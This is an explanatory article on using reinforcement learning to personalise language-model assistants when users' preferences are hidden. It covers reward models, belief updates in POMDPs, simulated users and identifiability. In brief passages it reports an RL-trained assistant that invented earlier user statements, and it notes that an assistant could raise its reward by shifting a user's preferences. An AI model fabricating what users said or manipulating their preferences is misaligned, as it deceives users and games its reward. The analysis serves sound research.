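# Personalising language-model assistants by reinforcement learning when the user's profile is hidden

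## What it means for an assistant to learn a hidden user profile

Personalising a language-model assistant means fitting its answers to the person who asks. A person's user profile consists of the traits, circumstances and preferences that affect which answer is best for them. The assistant receives only text and never observes the profile, so it estimates the profile from the text. This estimate, the inferred profile, can be a written description, a set of attribute values or a list of probabilities.

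*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask for the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and evidence-based protocols, and the other is a patient without medical training who wants plain instructions. An answer written for one would serve the other poorly, and neither is likely to say which kind of reader they are.

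### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do next. Each action the policy produces receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. For an assistant, the policy is the language model itself, and the action is its next response, given the conversation so far. The hard part is defining the reward, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer about back pain. Most people can, however, say which of two answers they prefer.

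Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives its reward from people's choices between responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect comparisons in which a person marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a piece of conversation and outputs a single number. Third, the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

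The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward. Training looks for the values of r that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. If two responses have equal reward, the formula predicts an even split; if A's reward is higher by about 1.4, it predicts that A wins four times in five. The result is at best a proxy for what people want, as Lambert stresses, so developers also restrain the policy from drifting far from the model it started as. RLHF is by now one stage among several in what developers call post-training, but it remains the main stage at which preferences about tone, length and manner enter a model.

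### Why one reward model averages over people

The formula has no term for who made the comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for missing information like this, which affects the judgement but never reaches the reward model. They imagine a college admissions chatbot trained on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most customers slightly but does much greater harm to the students who depend on the grant.

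Suppose 80 per cent of customers each gain 0.1 units of benefit when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and the other 20 per cent each lose 0.9. The response without the grant wins 80 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 1.4 higher, and the policy learns to give it to everyone. Average benefit then falls by 0.1 units per customer. The loss arises because the comparisons record how many customers prefer each response but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited comparisons over randomly drawn pairs, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) likewise derives an equivalence between the standard reward model and majority voting.

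Real comparisons are noisier than in this example, which helps a little. A person who barely cares picks almost at random, so mild preferences partly cancel out while strong ones show through. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, include this noise in their analysis and still find a loss. They describe RLHF as fitting the reward of a "mythical" user, the single imaginary person whose tastes best explain everybody's comparisons. They measure distortion, which is the best average benefit any policy could achieve divided by the average benefit of the policy that training produces. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 on some population, where β expresses how sharply people's choices follow their benefits. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β when the policy has to stay near its starting point. These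 are worst cases over all possible populations, so little can be inferred from them about the size of the loss for any actual product, but they show that training for this imaginary average user does not guarantee good results for users on average.

Averaging can also fail every user. If half of a tutor's pupils learn best through stories and half through hands-on work, comparisons between the two kinds of lesson split evenly. Both kinds then receive equal rewards, and training gives the tutor no reason to choose one over the other for any pupil. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) traces the problem to the assumption that all the comparisons derive from a single utility function, when they come from several kinds of people.

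In principle, however, a reward model can use any information in its input. Once a pupil has written that stories work better for them, that sentence is part of the conversation, and the model can score a story lesson higher from then on. Much of the work on personalisation is about getting such information into the text or another input to the model.

### Profile, memory and cold start

The most direct way to tell an assistant about a user is to write the information down in advance. A user fills in a form, or a company condenses the records it already holds, and the assistant reads the description before it answers. *RLPF* (2024) automates the condensing by training a language model to summarise a person's past activity, with a reward based on how useful the summary is for predictions about that person. People can read and correct a profile in plain text, which they could hardly do with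 a vector of numbers. However, nobody can check the profile against a correct summary, because a record of someone's activity does not come with one.

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to past chats in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They train one model to summarise each user's preferences, characteristics and earlier conversations, and give the summary to the reward model as an extra input. Reward-model accuracy rose by between 11 and 77 per cent over the standard Bradley–Terry model. This fits the diagnosis that the standard model's predictions suffered because it lacked information about the user.

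An assistant has neither a written profile nor a memory of a new user. Researchers call this situation the cold start, and Bose and colleagues define it as inferring preferences from minimal interaction when no data about the particular user exist. They point out that it also arises for people with long histories, whenever a new task depends on preferences that earlier chats did not cover. The same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology, so a year of conversations about one subject is weak evidence of what they want in the other.

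The cold start is also hard because most of what an assistant could ask about does not matter to a given user. In the benchmark that Bose and colleagues use, preferences on a task can differ along 20 to 30 dimensions, such as level of detail, use of analogies and emotional tone, and a typical simulated user cares about two to four of them. Their assistant works with the 15 most relevant dimensions and may ask five questions. If three of the 15 matter to the user, five questions about randomly chosen dimensions will cover one of the three on average.

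The remaining source is inference during the conversation. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* because they consider methods that rely on extensive history to be of limited use for new users. They reward a model for learning about the user during the dialogue. An assistant can ask outright, as Bose and colleagues' assistant does before answering, or try something and adjust to the reaction. Theorists treat the task as a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. A product can combine all three sources, using a written profile or a memory as the starting estimate that the conversation revises.

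### Simulated users

An assistant needs to interact with many unfamiliar users to learn by reinforcement how to discover their profiles. Researchers mostly use simulated users, which are language models prompted to talk as a person with a given profile.

Old transcripts contain a pupil's answers to the questions a teacher asked, but no answers to the new questions that an assistant acting as tutor asks during training. Each round of training therefore needs fresh conversations with the current version of the policy. Hiring people for this is slow and expensive. Lambert describes a contract of roughly $500,000 as a small one for human preference data, with delivery in weekly batches over about six weeks, and reports that many teams new to RLHF use feedback from AI models instead. A simulated user replies immediately, and because researchers write its profile, they can check whether the assistant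 inferred it correctly.

The tutor example comes from Education Dialogue, a simulation of this kind that Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues built and released in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024). They prompted Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, to write whole conversations between a schoolteacher and a pupil. The prompt specified a topic, how the pupil likes to learn, how the pupil reacts to other kinds of lesson, and how the teacher likes to teach. It also included the sentence "The teacher does not know that beforehand" about the pupil's preference. In one dialogue, about the periodic table, a pupil who needs discussion grows anxious because the teacher insists on lecturing, and finally breaks off the conversation. The researchers then trained two smaller models on these conversations, one to play the teacher and one to play the pupil. A large model,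 in place of human raters, compared pairs of conversations and chose the better lesson. Shani and colleagues state that the goal in this environment is to match that large model's preferences rather than a human rater's.

Wan and colleagues reuse the simulated pupil but limit it to two ways of learning. For each training conversation, they pick one at random and write it into the pupil's prompt. One is hands-on activity. They call the other lecture-based learning when describing the set-up and story-telling when reporting results, but in their sample dialogues the pupil asks for stories and games. In a lesson on the circulatory system, the tutor starts with no information about the pupil and offers a hands-on activity. The pupil is unsure and mentions usually learning better through stories or games, so the tutor turns the lesson into the adventures of a superhero who travels through the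 body. There are only two user types (a user type is one of a finite list of possible profiles), each pupil keeps the same type throughout, and this pupil revealed its type in a single sentence. If the pupil had said only "I'm not sure", the tutor would have learned little about its type.

Simulated users also differ in how much information they volunteer. Bose and colleagues use simulated users that give minimal answers and volunteer nothing. When they tried a more forthcoming simulator, an assistant trained by reinforcement learning began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulator accepted them. How closely any of these simulated users resembles a person has to be tested separately.

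### What "the true profile" can mean

Whether the tutor inferred its pupil's profile correctly depends on what counts as the true profile. In an experiment with a simulated user, the true profile is the text that the researchers gave the simulator. For a real person, it could be what they say they want, or what they would endorse after some time to think and some experience of the alternatives.

Because a simulated pupil's profile is written in the simulator's prompt, anyone can check an inferred profile against it. If the pupil's preference is set to "stories", an inferred profile of "hands-on" is wrong by construction. The written profile is also much simpler than a real pupil's, and Wan and colleagues list their simplified traits among the limitations of their work.

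What real people say they want is different evidence from a preference that researchers assign. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) starts from PRISM, a dataset that pairs people's requests to language models with their survey answers about what they want from such systems. The researchers rewrote each request to express a preference they had assigned, such as a warm tone or a concise answer, and scored responses against that preference rather than the person's survey answers. In the tutoring half of the study, they also assigned a simulated student a hidden preference for direct explanation or guiding questions. Assigning preferences is reasonable because it gives a clear target, but a good score does not show that the person who made the original request would have been pleased.

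Bose and colleagues report how well responses match "users' stated preferences". The users are simulated and the statements come from profiles in the benchmark, which the phrase can obscure.

What a user would want on reflection is even further from what researchers routinely measure. Lambert collects reasons to doubt that preferences are as stable as reinforcement learning assumes. People have preferences about their own preferences, and what they want drifts with experience and changes with how a screen presents the options. Some behavioural economists doubt that preferences exist at all, except as a convenient summary of habits, norms and obligations. Even if preferences do exist, a person's answer to a survey can differ from their considered view a month later, and an assistant could match either one while missing the other.

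Most studies of learning a hidden profile measure only whether the assistant's guess agrees with the text given to a simulated user. An assistant that identifies the profile nine times in ten has recovered a label that the researchers wrote and instructed the simulated user to act out. The tutor example has the same limit. Nobody tested whether story lessons taught the simulated pupil more, and Shani and colleagues told their AI judge to consider clarity, enthusiasm and participation, but to ignore whether the pupil had understood the topic. A real pupil might enjoy stories, ask for them, and decide after the exam that lessons with experiments would have been more useful. A simulated pupil takes no exam, so a study of this kind would count the story lessons as a success.

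## Theory: personalisation as a decision problem with a hidden state

In the sample lesson on the circulatory system, the tutor offered a hands-on activity before it knew what kind of pupil it had. It could have used that turn to ask how the pupil likes to learn. Whether asking is worth a turn depends on how reliable the answer is and how much a well-matched lesson is worth. Both quantities enter one calculation in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions while part of the situation is hidden from it.

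### A conversation as a Markov decision process

The version with nothing hidden, a Markov decision process (MDP), has five components. Wan and colleagues define them for a conversation as follows:

- The state, s, is the conversation so far.
- The action, a, is the assistant's next response.
- The transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each possible next state. The next state is the old conversation plus the response and the user's reply, so only the reply is uncertain.
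- The reward, R(s, a), is a number that scores the response.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward that arrives k turns from now counts γ^k times as much as the same reward now.

The policy π chooses a response in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward to expect from the start of the conversation,

V(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …],

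and training searches for the policy with the highest value. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. A conversation meets this condition automatically if the state includes everything said so far. Because rewards add up over turns, a response that earns nothing itself can still be the best choice if it leads to better responses later.

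### Adding the hidden user type

None of these components refers to the user. Two pupils can react differently to the same offer and benefit differently from the same lesson, so Wan and colleagues add a user type, u, which stays fixed throughout the conversation. The transition function becomes T(s′ | s, a, u) and the reward becomes R(s, a | u). The full state is now the pair (s, u), but the assistant sees only s. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) sets out the general definition of a POMDP, in which the whole state may be hidden and the agent receives separate observations that depend on it. In Wan and colleagues' version, the user's reply is the observation.

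The assistant can hold a belief, b, which is a probability for each user type given the conversation so far. It begins with a prior, such as the share of each type among earlier users, and revises it after each reply by Bayes' rule:

b_new(u) ∝ P(reply | conversation, response, u) × b(u).

∝ means "proportional to". The assistant multiplies the two numbers for every type, then divides by their total so that the probabilities add to 1. A type gains probability if the reply was more likely from that type than from users on average. If every type was equally likely to give the reply, the belief does not change.

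To compare responses, the assistant weights each type's reward by its probability:

R_b(s, a) = Σ_u b(u) × R(s, a | u).

This is also an average over kinds of user, like the one a standard reward model learns, but it reflects uncertainty about a single person and changes with every reply. It can favour a compromise. Suppose a lesson that mixes stories with experiments is worth 0.7 to either type of pupil, while a specialised lesson is worth 1 to one type and 0 to the other. The mixed lesson is best at a belief of 0.5, and remains so until the belief in one type passes 0.7, when the lesson specialised for that type becomes better.

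If the assistant's model of how users reply is right, its belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the evidence about the user that the assistant needs from the past. This is because future rewards and replies depend only on the user's type and the point that the conversation has reached. Suppose two lessons have reached the same point, and the tutor holds the same belief in both although the pupils used different words. Every possible response then has the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next reply in both lessons, so the same response is best in both. If the tutor's model of how pupils reply is wrong, this is no longer guaranteed, and the belief may omit evidence that a better model would have used.

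### What a question is worth

Suppose that story pupils and hands-on pupils are equally common. When asked how they like to learn, story pupils answer "stories" with probability 0.9, and hands-on pupils give the same answer with probability 0.2, perhaps because stories sound like less work. Otherwise, pupils answer "hands-on". A matching lesson is worth 1 and a mismatched lesson 0. For simplicity, let γ be 1.

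If the tutor does not ask, it can only guess, and its expected reward is 0.50. If it asks and hears "stories", the update gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the story type and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the hands-on type. Dividing 0.45 by the total of 0.55 gives a belief of 0.82 that the pupil is the story type.

| Answer | Probability of this answer | Belief in story type | Best lesson | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
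| "Stories" | 0.55 | 0.82 | Story | 0.82 |
| "Hands-on" | 0.45 | 0.11 | Hands-on | 0.89 |

The expected reward, averaged over the two answers, is 0.85. Asking the question therefore raises the expected reward by 0.35, and the tutor should ask if the lost turn reduces it by less than that.

The question has value only if its answer could change the tutor's choice of lesson. Suppose the tutor already believes with probability 0.9 that it has a story pupil. The answer "hands-on" would lower that belief to 0.53, but a story lesson would still be the better choice. Neither answer changes the lesson, so the question has no value. With these probabilities, its value is positive only when the belief in the story type is between about 0.18 and 0.89.

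A second question with the same error rates, worded so that its errors are independent of the first question's, would add much less. It would raise expected reward by 0.06 if the first answer was "stories" and by nothing if it was "hands-on". Young and colleagues describe a common reward for telephone systems, which gives 20 points for a successful call and deducts one for each turn. On that scale, the tutor's first question is worth 7 points and a second question after "stories" is worth about 1.3. This is more than the one point deducted for the turn, so the tutor should ask again after "stories" but start the lesson after "hands-on".

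The general rule behind these sums is the Bellman equation, here with the conversation text left out for brevity:

V*(b) = max over a of [R_b(a) + γ Σ_reply P(reply | b, a) × V*(b_new)].

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the value of the position after the reply. A question's value comes from the second term, as does the value of any other response that different types of user would react to differently, such as the tutor's offer of a hands-on activity.

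### Fixed types, changing profiles and plain histories

If the user's type is fixed, old evidence counts as much as new. Suppose a pupil answers "stories" at turn one and "hands-on" at turn ten. One of the two answers must then have been misleading, and the belief in the story type ends at 0.36 whichever answer came first. The model cannot represent a pupil who has changed their mind. The assumption does little harm in a short conversation about a stable trait, and it keeps the calculation simple. Telephone systems likewise assumed that what a caller wanted stayed fixed.

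A model with a changing profile needs an extra step. Before it takes the new reply into account, the assistant works out how the profile may have moved since the last one:

b_new(u′) ∝ P(reply | u′, response) × Σ_u P(u′ | u, response) × b(u).

Suppose each pupil has a 10 per cent chance of switching type between turns. If "stories" is followed nine turns later by "hands-on", the belief that the pupil is the story type is now 0.13, and if the order is reversed, it is 0.78. Recent evidence counts for more, which is right if people do change at that rate.

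Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, apply this kind of model to health counselling. In their example, a user writes that they have been taking a new medication for two weeks. The user may be anxious about side effects, confidently tracking progress or thinking of stopping, and each case calls for a different response. The model's hidden state covers conditions like these, and the probability of the next state depends on the assistant's last action. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also uses a POMDP whose hidden state changes every turn, but its hidden state consists of the task the user wants done and the constraints revealed so far.

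A model in which the profile changes is more realistic, but it requires transition probabilities for changes that nobody observes. The update also uses the same transition probability whatever caused the change. For example, it doesn't distinguish between a pupil who comes to like stories because they were good and one who comes to like them because the tutor kept insisting on them. If the reward counts only matches between lesson and preference, the assistant can also raise it by changing the preference. The fixed-type model excludes this incentive by assuming that preferences don't change.

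Luo and colleagues also choose responses differently. They minimise the sum of two terms: the uncertainty about the user that will remain after the next reply, and a penalty for replies unlike those the system is designed to bring about. Reducing uncertainty is therefore a goal in itself. Under this objective, the tutor that is already 90 per cent sure of its pupil would still gain from asking, because its expected uncertainty would fall from 0.47 to 0.31 bits. In an ordinary POMDP the same question has no value, because no answer could change the lesson.

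Some researchers do without a hidden variable. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (2025) models personalisation as a plain MDP whose state is the dialogue history. The profile enters only through the simulated user, who replies in accordance with it, and through the reward, part of which scores how accurately the model infers it. Mathematically little is lost. Given the history, the probability of the next reply is an average over user types, with the belief as weights:

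P(reply | history, response) = Σ_u b(u) × P(reply | history, response, u).

With a fixed type, the best policy over histories therefore achieves as much reward as the best policy over beliefs. Using histories also means that researchers do not have to list the user types. However, it provides no measure of how sure the assistant is about the user's type. When a tutor gives a story lesson, an observer cannot tell from its policy whether it is acting on strong evidence or on a guess.

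*Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) reduces the state to the current message and the attributes inferred so far, because this takes less computation than processing the whole history. However, the shorter state can omit evidence of uncertainty. If the tutor records "prefers stories" after one hesitant remark, later states contain the attribute but not the hesitation. The action in this process is the attribute that the model infers, and it does not affect the user's next message. The process therefore cannot represent the benefit of asking a better question.

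### From telephone systems to assistance games

Researchers first used POMDPs for dialogue because speech recognition was unreliable. Young and colleagues report that recognisers got 15 to 30 per cent of words wrong in many real settings, such as public spaces and cars. In the late 1990s Levin and Pieraccini treated dialogue as an ordinary MDP and trained policies by reinforcement learning, but this work lost momentum because it did not model uncertainty explicitly. Roy, Pineau and Thrun proposed a POMDP in 2000, and Williams and Young developed the approach in a 2007 article. The hidden state consisted of the caller's goal, what the caller had just said and the relevant history of the call.

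A system with a belief over these states can combine weak evidence. If a caller repeats a destination and the recogniser lists it each time among its possible interpretations, the destination's probability rises even though no single recognition was certain. In 2010 researchers tested several systems on a live bus information line in Pittsburgh. A hand-coded system did slightly better when recognition was good, but two POMDP systems were more robust when it was poor. This supports tracking a belief when observations are noisy, although the noise in this test came from the microphone and the recogniser. The comparable difficulty for a text assistant is that people describe their preferences vaguely or not at all.

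*Personalizing a Dialogue System with Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a system for ordering coffee. The system estimates the value of each reply as the sum of a general part, learned from many customers, and a personal part, learned from a few of one customer's past orders. The personal part lets the system suggest a regular customer's usual drink at once, but it contributes nothing for a customer without past orders.

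den Hengst, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2019) studied recommendations of financial products in *Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Dialogue Management*. Their simulated customers were either laypeople, who could specify few requirements, or experts. The researchers compared two designs. One trains a separate policy for each group, so that habits suited to experts cannot leak into conversations with laypeople, but each policy then learns from fewer conversations. The other adds information about the customer to the belief and trains a single policy for everyone. That policy can learn when the information matters, although the groups' conflicting needs make its task harder.

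Another line of work came from robotics and AI safety. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. Such games are also called assistance games (*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP, and that the robot can act optimally using only the current visible state and its belief about the reward.

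The tutor's POMDP from Wan and colleagues treats the user as part of the environment, with fixed probabilities for each reply, whereas in an assistance game the human also chooses a policy and may act in order to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two office items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour, and starts with no view about the relative values, infers a strong average preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Compared with making two staples, the human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

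People may likewise exaggerate a preference or state it outright so that the assistant cannot miss it. If every pupil answered the tutor's question as clearly as possible, the question would be worth 0.50 instead of 0.35, but the tutor would then need to know how pupils choose their words. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that, in general, the belief update depends on the human's whole policy, because the meaning of one reply depends on what the person would have said otherwise. The definition also gives human and machine the same reward, so it does not fit an assistant that a company trains partly for its own revenue.

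### Why language models approximate the belief

Exact updates are impractical for a language-model assistant, first because there are too many possible profiles. Young and colleagues note that even a moderately sized telephone system can have more than ten billion states. To make this manageable, designers grouped similar goals or treated parts of the state as independent. In a second environment, where an assistant recommends exercise, Wan and colleagues describe each simulated user by 20 attributes. Even two possible values per attribute would give more than a million profiles. They reduce the number of cases by defining the user type as the exercise strategy that suits the person best, which merges all profiles that call for the same advice.

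The update also requires the probability of the user's exact reply under every type. The tutor example had only two possible answers, but real users write free text. A language model simulating the user can assign a probability to any sentence, but that probability depends mostly on spelling, length and phrasing unrelated to the profile, and it comes entirely from the model's simulation of how such a person would write.

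Researchers therefore train or prompt a model to estimate the user's profile directly from the text. Mo and colleagues did a version of this in 2016 with a "belief state vector", a weighted sum of word vectors from the dialogue in which older turns count for less. Its entries are not probabilities. Wan and colleagues use a separate user classifier that takes in the whole conversation and outputs a probability for each user type. They use these probabilities to compute rewards during training.

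The classifier reads the whole text afresh at every turn, so its successive outputs need not obey Bayes' rule. One easy check is that, before the tutor asks its question, the average of the beliefs it may end up with, weighted by their probabilities, should equal its current belief (0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11 ≈ 0.50). If the average moves predictably in one direction whenever the tutor mentions experiments, the classifier is treating the tutor's own words as evidence about the pupil.

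Luo and colleagues stay closer to the original rule. They choose the belief q that minimises

KL(q ‖ predicted belief) − E_q[log P(reply | state)],

where the first term measures how far q departs from what the model predicted before the reply, and the second rewards states that explain the reply well. If q can be any distribution, the minimum is exactly the Bayesian answer. The approximation enters because q has a restricted form and because the probabilities inside the formula are themselves learned.

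*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) has the policy work from the conversation history and asks the assistant at each turn to rank candidate descriptions of the task. The ranking is only a measurement and does not enter the conversation. It can show that the right candidate has moved to the top, but a lead of 51 to 49 gives the same ranking as 99 to 1. A classifier's probabilities distinguish these cases if they are accurate. Wan and colleagues assume in their theory that their classifier makes the best possible use of the conversation. In their tutoring experiments, the classifier is a prompted Gemma 7B, a small Google model that they do not update during training.

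## Theory: why the inferred profile can be wrong however long the dialogue runs

The inferred profile can be wrong for three reasons, so a better classifier alone would not make it reliable. First, the assistant may have heard too little from the user, which more replies would correct. Second, two profiles may lead to exactly the same replies, in which case no number of replies can distinguish them. Third, the assistant may have a wrong model of how people talk, so it misreads the replies and grows more certain of the wrong profile as the dialogue continues.

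### Twenty replies from a polite pupil

Suppose the tutor opens each topic by offering a story lesson, which the pupil accepts or declines. The tutor assumes that story pupils accept 90 per cent of these offers and hands-on pupils 30 per cent, that each reply depends only on the pupil's type, and that both types are equally common. If b is the tutor's belief that the pupil is the story type, then b starts at 0.5 and its log-odds, ln(b / (1 − b)), start at zero. Each acceptance adds ln(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.10 to the log-odds, and each refusal subtracts ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.95.

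If the tutor's assumptions are right, each reply from a hands-on pupil lowers the log-odds by 1.03 on average. But three in ten hands-on pupils accept the first offer, and the tutor then assigns a probability of 0.75 that the pupil is a story pupil. After five replies, the tutor rates the wrong type as more likely for only 3 per cent of hands-on pupils, and after 20 replies for about one in a thousand.

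Real systems face the same shortage of evidence when they learn a reward model for each person. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) lists this as a challenge, because one individual's comparisons may not be rich enough. Data from similar users can partly make up for the shortage. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Wu, Xu and colleagues record how often each item won and lost in a user's comparisons, group users with similar records, and estimate one set of preferences per group. They prove that this recovers the preferences of almost all users if each group supplies enough comparisons. The proof assumes that every user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model.

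Now suppose that a hands-on pupil is polite and accepts 70 per cent of the offers, while the tutor's assumptions stay as they were. Each reply changes the log-odds of the story type by an average of

0.7 × 1.10 − 0.3 × 1.95 ≈ +0.185.

After 20 replies the log-odds average about 3.7, or a belief of 0.98 in the wrong type, though individual conversations vary a good deal. The belief favours the wrong type for about 77 per cent of such pupils after 20 replies and about 92 per cent after 100, so the error becomes more common as the dialogue gets longer.

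The tutor goes wrong because it can only compare the two types in its model. An acceptance rate of 70 per cent fits the story type's 90 per cent better than the other type's 30 per cent, and any rate above about 64 per cent pushes the belief towards the story type. But neither type fits well, and a real story pupil would decline six or more of 20 offers only about 1 per cent of the time. The belief of 0.98 does not reflect this poor fit, because the update divides by the total across both types and so measures only which fits better. A separate check of how well the leading type explains the replies would give grounds for doubting the belief.

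The replies contain enough evidence to identify the pupil's type. If the tutor knew that hands-on pupils accept 70 per cent of offers, the same 14 acceptances and six refusals would lower its belief in the story type to 0.04. But if both types accepted offers equally often, the belief would stay at 0.5 however long the dialogue ran. Only a different question could then help, such as asking the pupil to choose between two lessons.

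| Hands-on pupil in four situations | Assumed acceptance (story / hands-on) | Actual acceptance | Average change in log-odds per reply | Typical belief in story type after 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.03 | Almost 0 |
| Types behave alike | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Polite pupil, wrong model | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.185 | 0.98 |
| Polite pupil, correct model | 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.154 | 0.04 |

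In the second situation, the profiles are not identifiable. Profiles are identifiable when different ones produce different observable behaviour, so that enough data could tell them apart. For comparisons, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of how people choose identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of choices made according to it contains enough information to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. This definition does not consider how well any algorithm uses the data.

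A lack of identifiability does harm only when the profiles that cannot be told apart call for different responses. If two types of pupil reply alike and also learn best from the same lesson, a tutor who confuses them does no harm. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) gives a condition for when a varied population helps a learner find each user's best response. The condition considers only alternatives that are hard to distinguish statistically and would change the recommendation.

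### What comparisons from many people can identify

The tutor usually gets its acceptance rates from data collected from many earlier users. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) cites a proof that the comparisons in such data completely determine the best policy if there is one reward function, the person sees everything relevant, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. This guarantee fails when the comparisons come from people who differ and nobody records who made which.

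Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context broadly enough to include the day of the week, random error and the instructions a rater received, as well as the rater's identity. To account for it, they predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. When they tested this on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without access to the instructions. A wide distribution indicates that something outside the text affects people's judgements, but not what it is. They also point out that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in order to influence the learned reward, which is another reason a choice may not mean what the model assumes.

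Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether anonymous comparisons reveal which types of user exist and how common each type is. In their model, a user's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the weights β differ between users. Suppose half the population has weights β and the other half has −β. For any two responses, the two halves have equal and opposite preferences, so each response wins half the time. A population with no preferences would produce the same data. If each user makes only one choice between two responses, even data from infinitely many users cannot distinguish the two populations.

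Choices among three options can reveal a split in preferences that choices between two options hide. Suppose a story lesson scores +1 on a single feature, a mixed lesson 0 and an experiment −1, and half the pupils have a weight of 2 and half a weight of −2. Every pair of lessons splits the pupils evenly, but when they choose among all three, only 12 per cent take the mixed lesson, compared with a third of pupils who have no preference. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 econometrics theorem that one choice among three or more options per user identifies the whole distribution of weights under certain conditions: the responses must vary enough in every feature, extreme weights must be sufficiently rare, and the options shown must not depend on the user's type. An assistant that already personalises can violate the last condition, because it shows more story lessons to pupils it classifies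 as preferring stories.

Their experiment suggests that the practical gain from a third option is modest. They simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user, and trained a separate model for each group that their algorithm found. Offering three options instead of two raised accuracy from 51.5 to 58.4 per cent for one of the opposites and from 55.0 to 58.4 per cent for the other, but lowered it slightly for the third personality. Training with the true labels and plenty of data gave between 71 and 77 per cent. Identifiability means that the answer can be recovered with enough data, but a given dataset can still be much too small.

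The theorem also describes a population, so it could supply the tutor's prior but could not identify a particular pupil's type. For a single person, Chidambaram and colleagues show that binary comparisons do identify the weights if there are at least as many independent pairs as weights. In the benchmark with 15 preference dimensions, that would require at least 15 pairs. The result also assumes that the person's probability of choosing each response is known, and estimating a probability takes repeated choices. Five questions are far too few unless the assistant already knows something about which preferences tend to occur together.

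Even an exact measurement of how people's answers divide doesn't show why they disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a question on which anonymous answers split 50–50. Half the people may firmly want one response and half the other, everyone may be answering at random, or everyone may have no preference and choose only because they have to. The first case calls for personalisation, the second for averaging out noise, and the third for asking a better question or abstaining, but the data are identical in all three. They prove that no test based on such data can reliably separate cases like these.

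Saravanan and colleagues propose collecting different data. If people may answer "neither", the share who do so measures how many lack a preference. If each person answers the same question twice, lasting disagreement can be measured as the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which people contradict their own earlier answer. In a population split evenly between two firm preferences, two random people disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so the difference is 0.5. If everyone answers at random, both rates are 0.5 and the difference is zero. The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from the influence of their lasting type. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, random choices would look like firm preferences. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data built to match their proofs.

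Anonymous comparisons also cause problems if a developer who doesn't know users' types trains a single policy for everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that no number of anonymous comparisons is enough to learn the average reward over user types. Standard training can instead favour a compromise that nobody strongly wants, such as a medium-length summary when most users strongly prefer a long or a short one. The result can also depend on which alternatives the developers included in the comparisons. A second comparison from the same user allows an approximate correction.

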